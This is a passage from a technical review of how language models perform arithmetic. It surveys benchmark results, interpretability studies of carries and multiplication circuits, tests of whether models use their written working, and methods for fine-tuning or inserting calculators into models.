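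GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished every reply, so their errors were wrong sums. GPT-6.1 Sol made three errors on sums of 300 and 1,000 digits, which contain about 5,000 close columns in total. Even if all three came from close carries, the error rate would be only 0.06% per close column. The two models' wrong answers differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits. A single wrong carry usually changes one digit, or a few if it passes through several 9s. If a stretch of random digits were shifted, about nine in ten would be wrong, so 637 wrong digits would fit a shift across roughly 700 columns.

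These scores depend on long reasoning. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (October 2026) reported results for several open models with their thinking mode turned off. On 35-digit sums, Qwen3-32B got 26% right when it answered directly, 14% when it wrote out its reasoning, and 39% when the prompt gave it a rule for removing and adding the last digits one column at a time. With the rule, the model removed the digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps. Errors in removing digits would spoil only about 3% of 35-digit answers, so most of the failures must have come from other steps, such as carrying or recording digits. For the other models, the rule almost never beat the better of the two simpler prompts.

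More thinking can also lower accuracy on easier problems. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) compared minimal and high thinking in Gemini 3 on a benchmark that mixes addition with many other number tasks. On longer numbers, high thinking raised accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0% and used 21 times as many tokens. On numbers of ordinary length, it lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 86.4%.

Mohsenvand also built a system that avoids both main kinds of error by splitting the work between a conventional program and Qwen3.5-0.8B with a small trained add-on. The program lines up the digits and shows the network one column at a time, from right to left. The network sees only the carry and two digits, either of which can be blank, so there are 242 possible cases. Mohsenvand checked them all and proved that a network that gets every case right will add numbers of any length correctly, as long as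 the surrounding program works as specified. The system got all 100 test sums right, while the original Qwen3.5-0.8B, working alone, got none.

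## Explaining why exact multiplication breaks down

With two operands, each column of a sum passes on at most 1. Multiplication produces much larger carries, and most columns combine several pairs of digits. For 36×59 = 2124, the columns are:

| Column | Products of digits | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 6×9 = 54 | 0 | 54 | 4 | 5 |
| Tens | 3×9 + 6×5 = 27 + 30 | 5 | 62 | 2 | 6 |
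| Hundreds | 3×5 = 15 | 6 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Thousands | none | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If we number the digits of both operands from the right, starting at 0, the total for column k is

t(k) = Σ a(i) b(j) + ⌊t(k−1)/10⌋

where the sum runs over all pairs with i + j = k. The digit is t(k) mod 10, and the carry is ⌊t(k)/10⌋. Two four-digit numbers have 16 pairs of digits, which feed the columns unevenly:

| Column | Pairs in this column | Pairs that can affect the digit | Largest possible carry in |
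|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tens | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| Thousands | 4 | 10 | 26 |
| Ten thousands | 3 | 13 | 35 |
| Hundred thousands | 2 | 15 | 27 |
| Millions | 1 | 16 | 18 |
| Ten millions | 0 | 16 | 9 |

The first and last digits of a product have shortcuts that the middle digits lack. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the operands, and a good estimate of the product's size usually gives the first digit. On a logarithmic scale, that estimate takes only an addition: log₂ 36 + log₂ 59 = 5.17 + 5.88 = 11.05, which is log₂ 2124.

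### Accuracy by length, with and without working

Without written working, good models currently reach their limit at about four digits. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026) reports that most models score above 90% on three-digit products and describes five-digit products as beyond frontier models, so it tests models on four-digit products.

Working helps a lot, but it did not make most models of 2025 reliable. The table shows more of the results from Kreitner and colleagues, who used numbers with up to 15 significant digits:

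| Model | Addition, long reasoning | Addition, little or none | Multiplication, long reasoning | Multiplication, little or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 92.4% | 74.6% | 63.6% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 92.0% | 64.4% | 64.2% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.0% | 82.2% | 42.2% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.0% | 72.2% | 27.8% | 13.6% |

With long reasoning, GPT-5 was far ahead of these models on multiplication.

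Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, varied the length of the numbers directly and asked seven older models to multiply step by step. GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 100% up to eight digits, while accuracy for some of the others fell sharply at four or six. All seven scored zero at 15. But the scoring accepted any answer within 0.5% of the right one. The product of two eight-digit numbers has 15 or 16 digits, so an answer could pass with only the first few correct. The 100% scores are therefore weak evidence of exact multiplication. The zeros at 15 digits are more informative, because they mean that no answer came within even 0.5%.

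### Rough size before exact digits in Gemma 4

Juan and colleagues left multiplication out of their main comparison of text and images because control over the answer was more spread out and changed from layer to layer. In an appendix, they examined how Gemma4-12B-it multiplies numbers up to 99 by a single digit. For 36×9 = 324, the units total is 6×9 = 54, and the tens total is 27 plus the carried 5, which is 32.

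The approximate size of the product became readable at earlier layers than its exact value. At layers where a probe for the exact product rarely ranked the right answer first, the answer was often among its top few candidates. Another probe could already read waves at those layers with periods long enough to span the whole range of products. Around layer 35, the exact product suddenly became much easier to read. These results are consistent with the model forming a rough estimate that later layers refine, although a single noisy representation that gradually sharpened would produce similar probe results.

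Juan and colleagues then searched for directions that controlled each intermediate total. Swapping the units total had its clearest effect around layer 36, and swapping the tens total had a weaker effect that lasted through the later layers. By layer 43, the directions that controlled the final product overlapped most with those for the tens total. The directions found for the units total at layer 36 had gradually lost alignment with the rest.

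These results are weaker evidence of column-by-column multiplication than they may seem. When the second operand has one digit, the tens total is just the product without its last digit. In 36 × 9 = 324, for example, the tens total is 32. A model that has the answer therefore also contains the tens total, even if it never computed that total as a separate step. Only the units total, 54, includes something the answer doesn't show, which is the carry of 5.

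Another test compared problems whose products end in the same two digits, such as 36×9 = 324 and 62×2 = 124. Swapping the tens total between them worked almost perfectly when the researchers scored the variable itself, but much less often when they required the complete answer to change. These directions alone therefore don't fully control the whole product.

### Which digits go wrong

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small open models 16,991 products and made them answer immediately. Overall accuracy ranged from 25.0% for Llama-3.2-3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, which beat the larger Qwen3.5-2B at 56.4%. Gemma 4 E2B's scores show how accuracy falls with length:

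| Digits in the operands | Pairs of digits | Most pairs in one column | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 2 | 40% |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 2 | 18% |
| 2 and 4 | 8 | 2 | 11.6% |
| 3 and 3 | 9 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3 and 4 | 12 | 3 | 0.8% |

The third and fourth rows both have six operand digits, and the number of digit pairs differs by only one, yet accuracy falls by more than three quarters. A plausible reason is that the middle column of a three-by-three product combines three pairs instead of two.

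Wrong answers were usually close to the correct product. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers missed by 1.1% on average, or about 23 for a product of 2124. Of its wrong digits, 64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by one. Bolton and colleagues attribute this to carries, but a slightly wrong estimate of the product's size would also change a leading digit by one.

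Of Qwen3.5-2B's 3,542 wrong tens digits, 92.7% differed from the right digit by an even number, compared with about 44% expected by chance. For 36×59, which is 2124, the model would therefore be more likely to write 2144 than 2134. A carry that was off by one would instead make the tens digit wrong by an odd number.

Bolton and colleagues conclude that the model tracks parity more reliably than exact digits. The product's parity doesn't determine the parity of its tens digit, but its remainder after division by 20 does. A model can compute that remainder from the operands' remainders. For 36×59, these are 16 and 19, and 16×19 = 304 leaves 4, so the product must end in 04, 24, 44, 64 or 84. A model that represented this remainder and the approximate size, but not the remainder after division by 100, would make exactly these errors. Some of the addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B have period 20,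 so such a code is at least plausible. One could test this by counting how many wrong answers miss by a multiple of 20.

The pattern was weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B (69.5%) and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (67.9%). It was absent in the Llama and Gemma models, which were also the least accurate, so other errors may have hidden any such pattern.

The noise account of addition errors didn't fit multiplication either. Bolton and colleagues fitted it to Qwen3.5-2B's two-digit products and got an R² of −1.74, which is worse than assuming a constant error rate. The model was less accurate on products with more carrying columns. But products with no carries, such as 40×22, also tend to have small digits and zeros, so carries may not be the only reason.

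### A small model that learned the middle digits

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that fails at four-digit multiplication with one that succeeds. Both are transformers with two layers and four attention heads per layer, trained from scratch on the same 80,800 problems, with all digits written in reverse order.

One model was trained only on problems and answers. The other was trained with implicit chain-of-thought training, in which the data at first also included written working, in a format that would show 12×34 as 48 + 360 (408) = 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer remained. This second model got 100% of test products right, while the one trained on direct answers got about 1%. A larger model with 12 layers,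 also trained on direct answers, did no better.

Bai and colleagues found that the successful model uses attention to select pairs of digits and store information about them for later. Take 2365×4374 = 10,344,510. The hundreds column needs 3×4, 6×7 and 5×3, plus a carry of 6, for a total of 75 and a digit of 5. The model gets the ingredients in two steps:

1. In the first layer, heads at earlier positions each attend to a pair of digits. At the final 4 of 4374, they attend to the 3 of 2365 and that 4. At the 3 of 4374, one head attends to 6 and 7 and another to 5 and 3. At the units digit of the answer, which the model has already written, heads collect the pairs for the tens column.
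2. When the model is about to write the hundreds digit, heads in the second layer attend to those positions and retrieve what they stored.

The attention pattern forms a tree, with the answer digit at the root and the operand digits as leaves. Swapping single operand digits confirmed that the successful model's middle digits depend on the operand digits they should. The model trained on direct answers lacked some of these dependencies. Probes also recovered the column totals t(k) much more accurately from the successful model.

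When a first-layer head splits its attention between digits a and b, it outputs a weighted average of two vectors:

output = αA(a) + (1−α)B(b)

The outputs for all pairs form a Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of a point from one set and a point from another. Plotted in three dimensions, it looks like ten clusters, one per value of a, each containing a small copy of the same shape for the values of b. Bai and colleagues say that the heads represent partial products this way. More precisely, each output identifies the two digits to be multiplied. It doesn't yet contain their product because it is a weighted average, so the MLP must compute it.

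In the model's final layer, the digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism. The even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits the other, and each digit sits opposite the one that differs from it by 5. Five Fourier components and a constant reproduce the final-layer values with a median R² of 0.99. The same components would explain only about 56% of the variance in ten random values on average, so the pattern is real. The failed model had no similar structure.

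During direct training, the model soon learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits in between. Bai and colleagues then repaired direct training with an additional objective:

loss = prediction loss + λ · average of (z(k) − t(k))²

Here z(k) is a linear readout from the second layer's attention heads, and λ sets the weight of the new term. This term trains the model to represent each column total (the "running sum"). With it, the same two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without training on written-out intermediate steps.

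The proposed explanation for the original failure is long-range dependencies, where a digit depends on many tokens far back in the text. The repair only partly supports this explanation, because it also gives the model the intermediate values. A total of 75 gives much more guidance than the digit 5, which is equally consistent with 65 or 85. Direct training might fail because a large sum is hard to discover from its last digit, even when the operands are nearby.

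### Spaces that make carries learnable

A year later, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau's *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) got direct training to work without supplying intermediate values. They trained six-layer transformers on a million four-digit products, with answers written highest digit first. Three runs with a space token between digits got 89%, 80% and 78% of answers right, while the single run without spaces got 1%.

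Without spaces between digits, the vector at each digit must both represent that digit and predict the next one. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that spaces help because the vector at a space doesn't have to represent a digit. But spaces also give the model more positions at which to compute, including within the operands. Adding spaces to only the operands or only the answer would help distinguish these explanations.

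The vectors at the space before the thousands digit formed a ring, ordered by the incoming carry. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers copied the vector at that space from a problem with a carry of 5 into one with a carry of 10. They matched the problems on the sum of the column's own products, so only the carry should make the digits differ. Copying the vector after the third, fourth and fifth of the six layers produced the digit implied by the new carry 46%, 67% and 84% of the time, respectively. When the carries differed by other amounts, copying the vector shifted the digit by the expected amount in 95% to 100% of cases.

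This is good evidence that the vector contains the information the model needs from the columns to the right. Because of the matching, it can't show whether the vector holds only the carry or the whole column total. The next column to the left differed in that its carry first appeared at the space before the neighbouring higher digit, which depends on the same information, and only later at the space before its own digit.

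The models learned the outer digits first and the middle ones last, as Bai and colleagues' repaired model mostly did. Most of the remaining errors were in the two middle digits, and nearly all were off by one. A slightly wrong carry or a small error in a digit's position on a circle could cause such errors.

### Capacity, training and text

These experiments help distinguish what a transformer can compute from what it learns to compute. Capacity can't explain the failure at four digits, because models with the same architecture succeed after a change in training or format. Capacity may still be a limit for longer numbers.

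Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) study that limit in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*. Addition and multiplication both belong to TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, and transformers with unlimited numerical precision can in principle express both. With fixed precision, they can express addition but not multiplication of arbitrarily long numbers.

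The two operations also differ in sensitivity. For a binary input x, the sensitivity of an output bit is

s(x) = number of input bits that change the output bit when flipped

Average sensitivity over all inputs grows in proportion to input length for the middle bits of a product, but much more slowly for any bit of a sum. Decimal digits show the same contrast. The product 36×59 is 2124. Changing it to 37×59, 46×59, 36×58 or 36×49 gives 2183, 2714, 2088 or 1764, and each change alters the tens digit. The sum 36+59 is 95. The same four changes give 96, 105, 94 and 85, and only two of them alter the tens digit. Amiri and colleagues draw on earlier work showing that transformers can represent highly sensitive functions only with very finely tuned weights, which training rarely finds.

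They also prove that the written working for the middle bit of an N-bit product must grow at least in proportion to N. The proof applies to transformers whose attention heads each attend to exactly one position. Fixing a small share of the input bits can draw these heads' attention to the fixed bits, so that every internal value depends on only a limited number of the remaining bits. If the working is short, fixing a few more bits determines all of it, and therefore the answer. But a small share of the input can't determine the middle bit of a product, so the working can't be that short. About N log N steps of working are enough for the whole product, compared with about N² for the school method.

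The theorem covers the worst case as numbers grow without limit, so it doesn't imply a threshold at four or five digits. It also doesn't cover attention that spreads over many positions, as real attention can. The theorem best helps explain why the middle digits are hard, and experiments support that explanation. When Amiri and colleagues trained small transformers on binary multiplication without working, accuracy was lowest in the middle of the answer. With the N log N working, the models succeeded at every length tested, up to 16 bits.

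*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model that breaks 983×43 into simple products, gets those right, and then writes 43,992 instead of 42,269. The paper concludes that six layers are too few to sum as many as nine terms in one step. Training or format is a likelier cause, because Satariyan and colleagues' best six-layer model gets 89% of products of two four-digit numbers right, and each of these involves 16 pairs of digits.

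The remaining explanation is that training on ordinary text may favor giving an answer without the working. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) gives a controlled example in which some training problems showed the school method before the answer and the rest gave only the answer. When 10% or 25% included the working, a model that always chose its most likely next token got almost nothing right. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, then raised accuracy to 100%. Presumably the model had learned to use the working but usually imitated the more common short format.

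Web text may have a similar effect, since people often state a product without showing how they got it. Training on it may also reward rough answers. If each digit is a token, a model that predicts 2144 instead of 2124 gets three of four tokens right, so its average prediction error can be low even if it rarely gets a complete product right. Both ideas are consistent with the small errors of pretrained models, but testing them would require training on text with different amounts of worked multiplication.

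### Whether models use the partial products they write

Writing out long multiplication can make up for a model's weakness at multiplying in a single pass only if the model uses the written steps. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this with two-digit products in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*. They prompted each model to write two partial products, add them and state the answer. For 39×44, the partial products are 156 and 1560, and their sum is 1716. While the model was writing, they changed one partial product by up to 9 in either direction. If 156 becomes 161, a model that adds the written numbers should continue with 1721.

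They tried this with each partial product in turn and counted a problem as following the working if the sum matched the changed number in at least one of the two trials:

| Model | Follows the written products | Correct answers with working |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.4% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.3% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.6% | 80.5% |

In most models, the written products often affect the sum, but on many problems the model seems to reach the sum another way. Qwen3-14B was more accurate than Qwen3-8B and relied less on the written working. A larger model may be able to produce more of these products directly, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

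Hong and colleagues interpret every other case as direct recall, which is too strong. The model could correct the false product 4×39 = 161, since the operands are still in its context, or it could add the changed numbers incorrectly. Addition errors matter most for Llama 3.1 8B, which often wrote two partial products followed by a sum that didn't match them.

Further training made the models rely more on their written steps. Hong and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers and for agreement between the written steps and internal signs of whether the model used them. With the best method for each model, accuracy rose from 34.7% to 46.0% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 62.9% to 81.4% in Gemma 2 9B and from 76.3% to 84.7% in Qwen3-8B. Among problems that had moved towards agreement, changing a partial product altered the output 72% of the time, up from 29%. Selecting those problems afterwards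 exaggerates the increase, but the full test set also showed a smaller one.

Models also need written working least on two-digit products. Frontier models could not solve five-digit products directly in mid-2026, so a correct answer at that length must depend on something the model wrote. Repeating the test at three, four and five digits would show whether models start to use their partial products at the length where their direct answers fail. Larger changes, such as replacing a partial product with one from another problem, would also make it easier to tell a model that ignores its working from one that adds badly.

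## Measuring what arithmetic fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on a narrower set of examples. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, raising its accuracy on unseen problems from 18.3% to 79.2%. These scores don't show what changed inside the model. Training might have strengthened an existing circuit, built a new one, or only taught the model to answer in the test's format.

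To investigate, researchers can compare the model's circuits before and after training:

1. Choose test problems and counterfactual prompts, and keep them out of the training data.
2. Find the circuit in the base model. Repeat the search with other problems, to see how much two circuits differ when the model hasn't changed.
3. Fine-tune the model and save checkpoints along the way.
4. Find the circuit in each checkpoint, using the same prompts and settings.
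5. Compare the components, the connections between them, and the size of their causal effects.

The repeat search matters because even an unchanged model can yield different circuits, as Li and Subramani found.

The comparison shows where the circuits differ, but it takes further tests to explain the gain in accuracy:

| What training did | What we would expect in the circuit | Test |
|---|---|---|
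| Strengthened an old circuit | Mostly the same parts, with larger effects | Removing the old parts from the tuned model removes most of the gain |
| Built a new circuit | Parts or connections that had little effect before | Removing only the new parts removes most of the gain |
| Taught a format | Little change in the parts that calculate | The base model already gives the right number a higher logit than any other number |

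A base model might continue "36+59=" with a line break, even though 95 has the highest logit among number tokens. Fine-tuning could raise the model's score without improving its addition.

### Three operands in Pythia 2.8B

Stolfo and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2023. Before fine-tuning, Pythia 2.8B correctly answered 0.9% of their questions with three operands, such as the difference between one number and the ratio of two others. They then fine-tuned it for two epochs on 29 kinds of question, with 1,000 sets of operands for each, and its accuracy rose to 39.7%.

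Before fine-tuning, patching the MLPs had large effects only in the early layers at the operands and in the last layer at the final position. After fine-tuning, patching a group of middle and late MLPs at the final position also had large effects. MLPs in the second half of the model at this position accounted for 24.7% of the total MLP effect, up from 13.5%.

These MLPs became important for three-operand questions only after fine-tuning, but they had already accounted for 43.2% of the effect on two-operand questions before it. Fine-tuning may therefore have extended an existing mechanism to three-operand questions, though a comparison of whole layers can't show whether the same neurons were involved. Patching also measures changes in the probabilities of right answers, so it can trace little successful calculation in a model that is right 0.9% of the time.

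The late MLPs also seem to do something different on the longer questions. When Stolfo and colleagues changed the operands but kept the answer fixed, their share in the trained model fell only from 24.7% to 13.6%, compared with a fall to 5.8% on two-operand questions. Intermediate results could explain the difference. Both 20−12/4 and 19−10/5 equal 17, but the first division gives 3 and the second gives 2, so MLPs that carry this intermediate result would still have an effect.

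Training on a task a model has already mastered may change much less. Stolfo and colleagues also compared LLaMA 7B with Goat, an existing version fine-tuned on arithmetic. On two-operand questions, the late MLPs' share was 36.1% in LLaMA and 33.5% in Goat. But the test included only questions with one-digit answers, which LLaMA already answered correctly 97.2% of the time. It left out harder problems, where training had more room to improve accuracy.

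Fine-tuning can also draw on number features from pretraining, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' GPT-2-XL.

### Training only selected parts

If a few components do most of the work, it might be enough to train only those. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ranked the attention heads of LLaMA2-7B by their effect on simple arithmetic, then trained only the highest-ranked ones on the training problems from four sets of math word problems. The table shows the resulting scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects:

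| Parts trained | Weights trained | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.6 | 46.0 |
| 8 heads | 0.017 billion | 25.4 | 45.1 |
| 32 heads | 0.067 billion | 27.4 | 46.4 |
| 32 heads and 3 MLP layers | 0.473 billion | 28.0 | 45.2 |
| 32 heads and all MLP layers | 4.396 billion | 29.2 | 43.9 |
| Whole model | all | 24.6 | 40.5 |

Training the MLPs as well improved the math score a little further but lowered the general score. Training the whole model gave lower scores on both tests than training 32 heads, but a slightly higher score on one of the other math sets (53.7% against 50.6%).

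These results show that training a small part of the model can be enough, but we can't tell whether the choice of heads mattered without a control that trains 32 random heads. Training few weights may preserve general knowledge regardless of which weights they are. Zhang and colleagues also rescaled the gradients of the selected heads, which is another difference from ordinary fine-tuning.

GSM8K also measures arithmetic only indirectly, since its word problems test reading as well as calculation. Four of the ten most important heads for GSM8K attended mainly to words and punctuation. Removing these four lowered accuracy by 26% on GSM8K but by only 2% on plain arithmetic.

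### Mixed expressions

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, extended this approach to expressions such as 3+(6−2). They first looked for circuits in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found that, on average, 1% of the connections recovered 85% of the full model's performance. Different operations relied on partly different heads. For instance, one late head brought operands to the final position in addition and subtraction but had no effect or a negative effect in multiplication and division.

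To find intermediate results, the researchers copied internal vectors into a neutral prompt, "0+(0−0)=", and checked which number the model produced. For 3+(6−2), the intermediate result is 4 and the answer is 7. Both intermediate results and answers became readable at the final position from about layer 31. In one group of expressions, the intermediate result then faded as the answer became clearer, which suggests that later layers turned the intermediate result into the answer.

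They tested this order on expressions of the form (a−b)+(c−d). Removing the 32 heads that mattered most to the MLP in layer 33 reduced how often the first difference was readable from 47% to 27% of cases, and how often the answer was readable from 81% to 26%. Removing the 32 heads that mattered most to the MLP in layer 36 left the figure for the first difference at 47% but reduced the figure for the answer to 21%. This fits a two-stage calculation, but the first group of heads also delivers operands, which the model would need even if it computed the answer without the intermediate differences.

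Li and colleagues then used the causal effects to set the learning rates for fine-tuning, instead of choosing some components to train and freezing the rest. They trained small models on expressions built in two or three rounds, where each round combines smaller expressions, and tested them on longer ones:

| Training method | 4 rounds | 5 rounds | 6 rounds | 7 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 29% | 18% | 15% |
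| Whole model | 77% | 52% | 30% | 22% |
| Selected components, as in Zhang and colleagues | 82% | 55% | 32% | 24% |
| Learning rates based on causal effects | 86% | 64% | 45% | 33% |

All three methods improved accuracy on expressions longer than those in training, and the new method improved it most, but accuracy still fell steeply at those lengths. Every operand and result stayed below 1,000, so the test did not cover longer numbers.

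Li and colleagues conclude that the identified components let the model reason robustly instead of memorizing expressions. The accuracies support only the narrower claim that these learning rates work well. Shuffling the learning rates among components would test whether the causal scores are responsible for the accuracies.

### Do connections change more than components?

Wang and colleagues followed the circuits themselves through training. They scored each connection by

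score = |(e′ − e) · average gradient of the loss|

where e is the signal that the connection carries on the original prompt and e′ is the signal on the counterfactual one. They averaged the gradient over five points between the two prompts. This approximates the effect of patching each connection, without a separate run for each. They kept the top 5% of connections as the circuit.

They then measured how much the circuit changed from one checkpoint to the next:

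change rate = average of (number of parts that changed / number of parts in the first circuit)

Connections changed at two to three times the rate of components. Most of the added and removed connections were in the middle layers. The same pattern appeared with full fine-tuning and with three methods that train few weights. It also appeared in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B for addition and subtraction. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning mainly strengthens existing mechanisms, but Wang and colleagues point out that those studies used tasks the models could already do or trained on general data. They conclude that on harder tasks, fine-tuning rewires the circuit into a new one.

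The difference between the two rates is weak evidence for this, because connections can by definition change more easily than components. A component normally counts as part of a circuit if at least one retained connection touches it, so a head with ten such connections can lose nine and still count as unchanged. Connections near the 5% cutoff can also enter or leave the circuit after tiny changes in their scores.

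To judge how much fine-tuning changes the circuit, we need to know how much the circuit varies when the model stays the same. Wang and colleagues altered between 10% and 90% of the problems, searched for the circuit again and calculated the share of connections the two circuits had in common. They used the results to show that circuits are more stable in the pretrained model than in a model with random weights. Comparing these overlaps with the overlap between the circuits before and after fine-tuning would show how much of the change is more than noise.

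The choice of counterfactuals also limits what we can conclude from the addition and subtraction circuits. The two prompts differed only in the operator, so the search could miss heads that carry the operands. The rewiring may therefore involve how the model selects an operation more than how it calculates the result.

### Using the changed circuit to guide training

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the changes were useful for training. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction:

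W′ = W + BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 32,768 adjustable numbers instead of about 4.2 million. The new method, CircuitLoRA, gave rank 32 to the five layers whose connections had changed most and rank 8 to the others. The control gave the higher rank to five random layers:

| Method | Weights trained | Addition and subtraction to 300 | Multiplication and division | Number sequences |
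|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.88% | 78.4% | 95.5% | 83.4% |
| Five random layers | 0.72% | 77.5% | 95.5% | 81.7% |
| CircuitLoRA | 0.72% | 82.7% | 96.0% | 92.2% |

The study of LLaMA2-7B lacked this kind of comparison with random layers, which suggests that the choice of layers matters on some tasks. But the chosen layers also had their own learning rate, so the comparison is fair only if the random layers had the same one. Another practical drawback is that the method needs a circuit from a model that has already been fine-tuned.

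For two-step problems such as (61−45)×45, Wang and colleagues combined the circuits for the two steps and compared the result with the circuit for the whole problem. Of the 100 highest-scoring connections in each, 69 were the same. But the addition and multiplication circuits shared 51, so much of that overlap may come from connections the model uses for any arithmetic prompt. Comparing the whole problem's circuit with each step's circuit separately would show how much combining them adds to the overlap.

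### Adding a calculator inside the model

Instead of training a model to calculate, researchers can insert exact arithmetic. In January 2025, Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, added a calculator to Llama 3.1 8B after an early layer and kept all the original weights fixed. The module works in three steps:

1. When the user's message ends, a trained part reads the operator and the digits of both operands from the model's internal vectors.
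2. A fixed program computes the result.
3. Another trained part feeds the result into the vectors at later positions, with gates that control how strongly it affects each one.

Gradients can't pass through the fixed program, so the researchers trained the first part separately, using labels for the correct operator and operands.

The module has 17 million weights. The researchers used BIG-bench Arithmetic, a test with numbers of up to five digits, to compare it with ordinary fine-tuning that added the same number of weights. The calculator version got 99% right overall and the ordinary version 70%. The difference was largest in multiplication, where the calculator version got 99% right and the ordinary version 22%.

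The training curves also show that much of a gain can come from learning the format. Every version started at zero because of trivial formatting mistakes, then improved quickly as it learned the template. A version without the calculator then stopped improving and ended level with ordinary fine-tuning. Dietz and Klakow suggest that it was using arithmetic it had learned in pretraining. If so, fine-tuning taught the model how to present its answers but did little to improve its multiplication.

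### Compiling a circuit into the weights

*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, November 2026) describes a program that calculates the weights of an arithmetic circuit and adds them to an existing model, using no training examples. In Granite 4.2 3B, the program expands the vector at each position from 2,560 to 3,700 coordinates, and the new coordinates hold the circuit's digits and carries. Added attention heads collect the digits, added neurons compute the result, and the circuit then raises the logits of the correct answer tokens. After the last digit, the original model continues the text.

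Even if the new coordinates are zero, they affect the old ones through the rescaling step in each layer, which divides by the typical size of all the coordinates. Sah corrects for this by multiplying the old coordinates by

√(2560/3700) ≈ 0.83

Without the correction, the model's score on a set of science questions fell from 76.7% to 57.5%.

The circuit handles addition and subtraction of numbers with up to six digits, and multiplication when the operands have no more than seven digits in total. On 1,200 problems, the modified Granite gave the right number 97.1% of the time and a modified Qwen 3.5 4B 99.5%. Versions fine-tuned with LoRA on 12,800 examples scored 42.2% and 61.7%. Sah reports two scores for the unmodified Qwen, 47.3% and 73.7%, so it's unclear whether fine-tuning helped that model.

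The fine-tuned versions had also learned a narrow format. When a calculation appeared in the middle of a sentence, they never continued the sentence fluently after the answer. The versions with the compiled circuit continued it fluently in 98% and 100% of 50 tests.

A correct calculation can still lower a model's accuracy if its output has the wrong format. Granite normally represents up to three digits as one token, but an early version of the circuit wrote one digit per token. On 60 word problems, accuracy fell from 68.3% to 36.7%, even though the circuit calculated correctly in 18 of the 19 problems that the model newly got wrong. The model apparently misread the unusual tokens. When the circuit wrote its results in Granite's normal tokens, accuracy rose to 70.0%.

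On the full GSM8K test, the circuit raised Granite's score only from 73.2% to 74.2% and Qwen's from 75.6% to 76.4%. The gains may be small because arithmetic mistakes cause few of these models' errors on word problems. They may also be small because the circuit stays inactive after dollar signs, with decimals and in longer chains of operations, all of which are common in such problems.

### Gains beyond the training range

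The clearest gain beyond the trained length came on the longer mixed expressions, where the best method more than doubled accuracy at seven rounds. Wang and colleagues tested their models on held-out problems from the same number ranges as the training data, and Stolfo and colleagues used the same question templates for training and testing. Neither study shows that fine-tuning helps with longer numbers or unfamiliar wording.

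Exact arithmetic doesn't remove the length limit either. The inserted calculator has a maximum length fixed before training. Dietz and Klakow did not test it on word problems. The compiled circuit stayed inactive on numbers of seven or more digits, so the original model answered as before. The circuit also failed to recognize "888+-25=" written without spaces.

These comparisons locate the parts of pretrained models that matter before and after fine-tuning. None measures how fine-tuning changes the calculation, for instance by making the number circles more accurate, adding heuristic neurons or improving the estimate of a carry. Researchers have compared internal column totals in small transformers that succeed at multiplication with those in ones that fail, but those models were trained from scratch.

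One could train a digit-by-digit model such as Mistral-7B only on three-digit sums and test it before and after on pairs of six-digit sums that differ in a single carry. If accuracy improved on the longer sums, copying only the changed weights of the late MLPs into the base model would show whether they account for the gain. Fitting the noise model of carrying before and after training would show whether the model had learned to estimate carries more precisely or had only become more likely to carry.

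## Using small arithmetic-only transformers as evidence about language models

A one- or two-layer transformer trained only on arithmetic is much easier to analyse than a language model. Researchers can choose all its training data, train hundreds of copies and sometimes test it on every possible problem. Several ideas about language models, including the Clock algorithm, began with these "toy" models. Toy models show what a transformer can learn when arithmetic is its only task, but we need evidence from a language model itself to know whether it has learned the same thing.

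### Modular addition and the Clock

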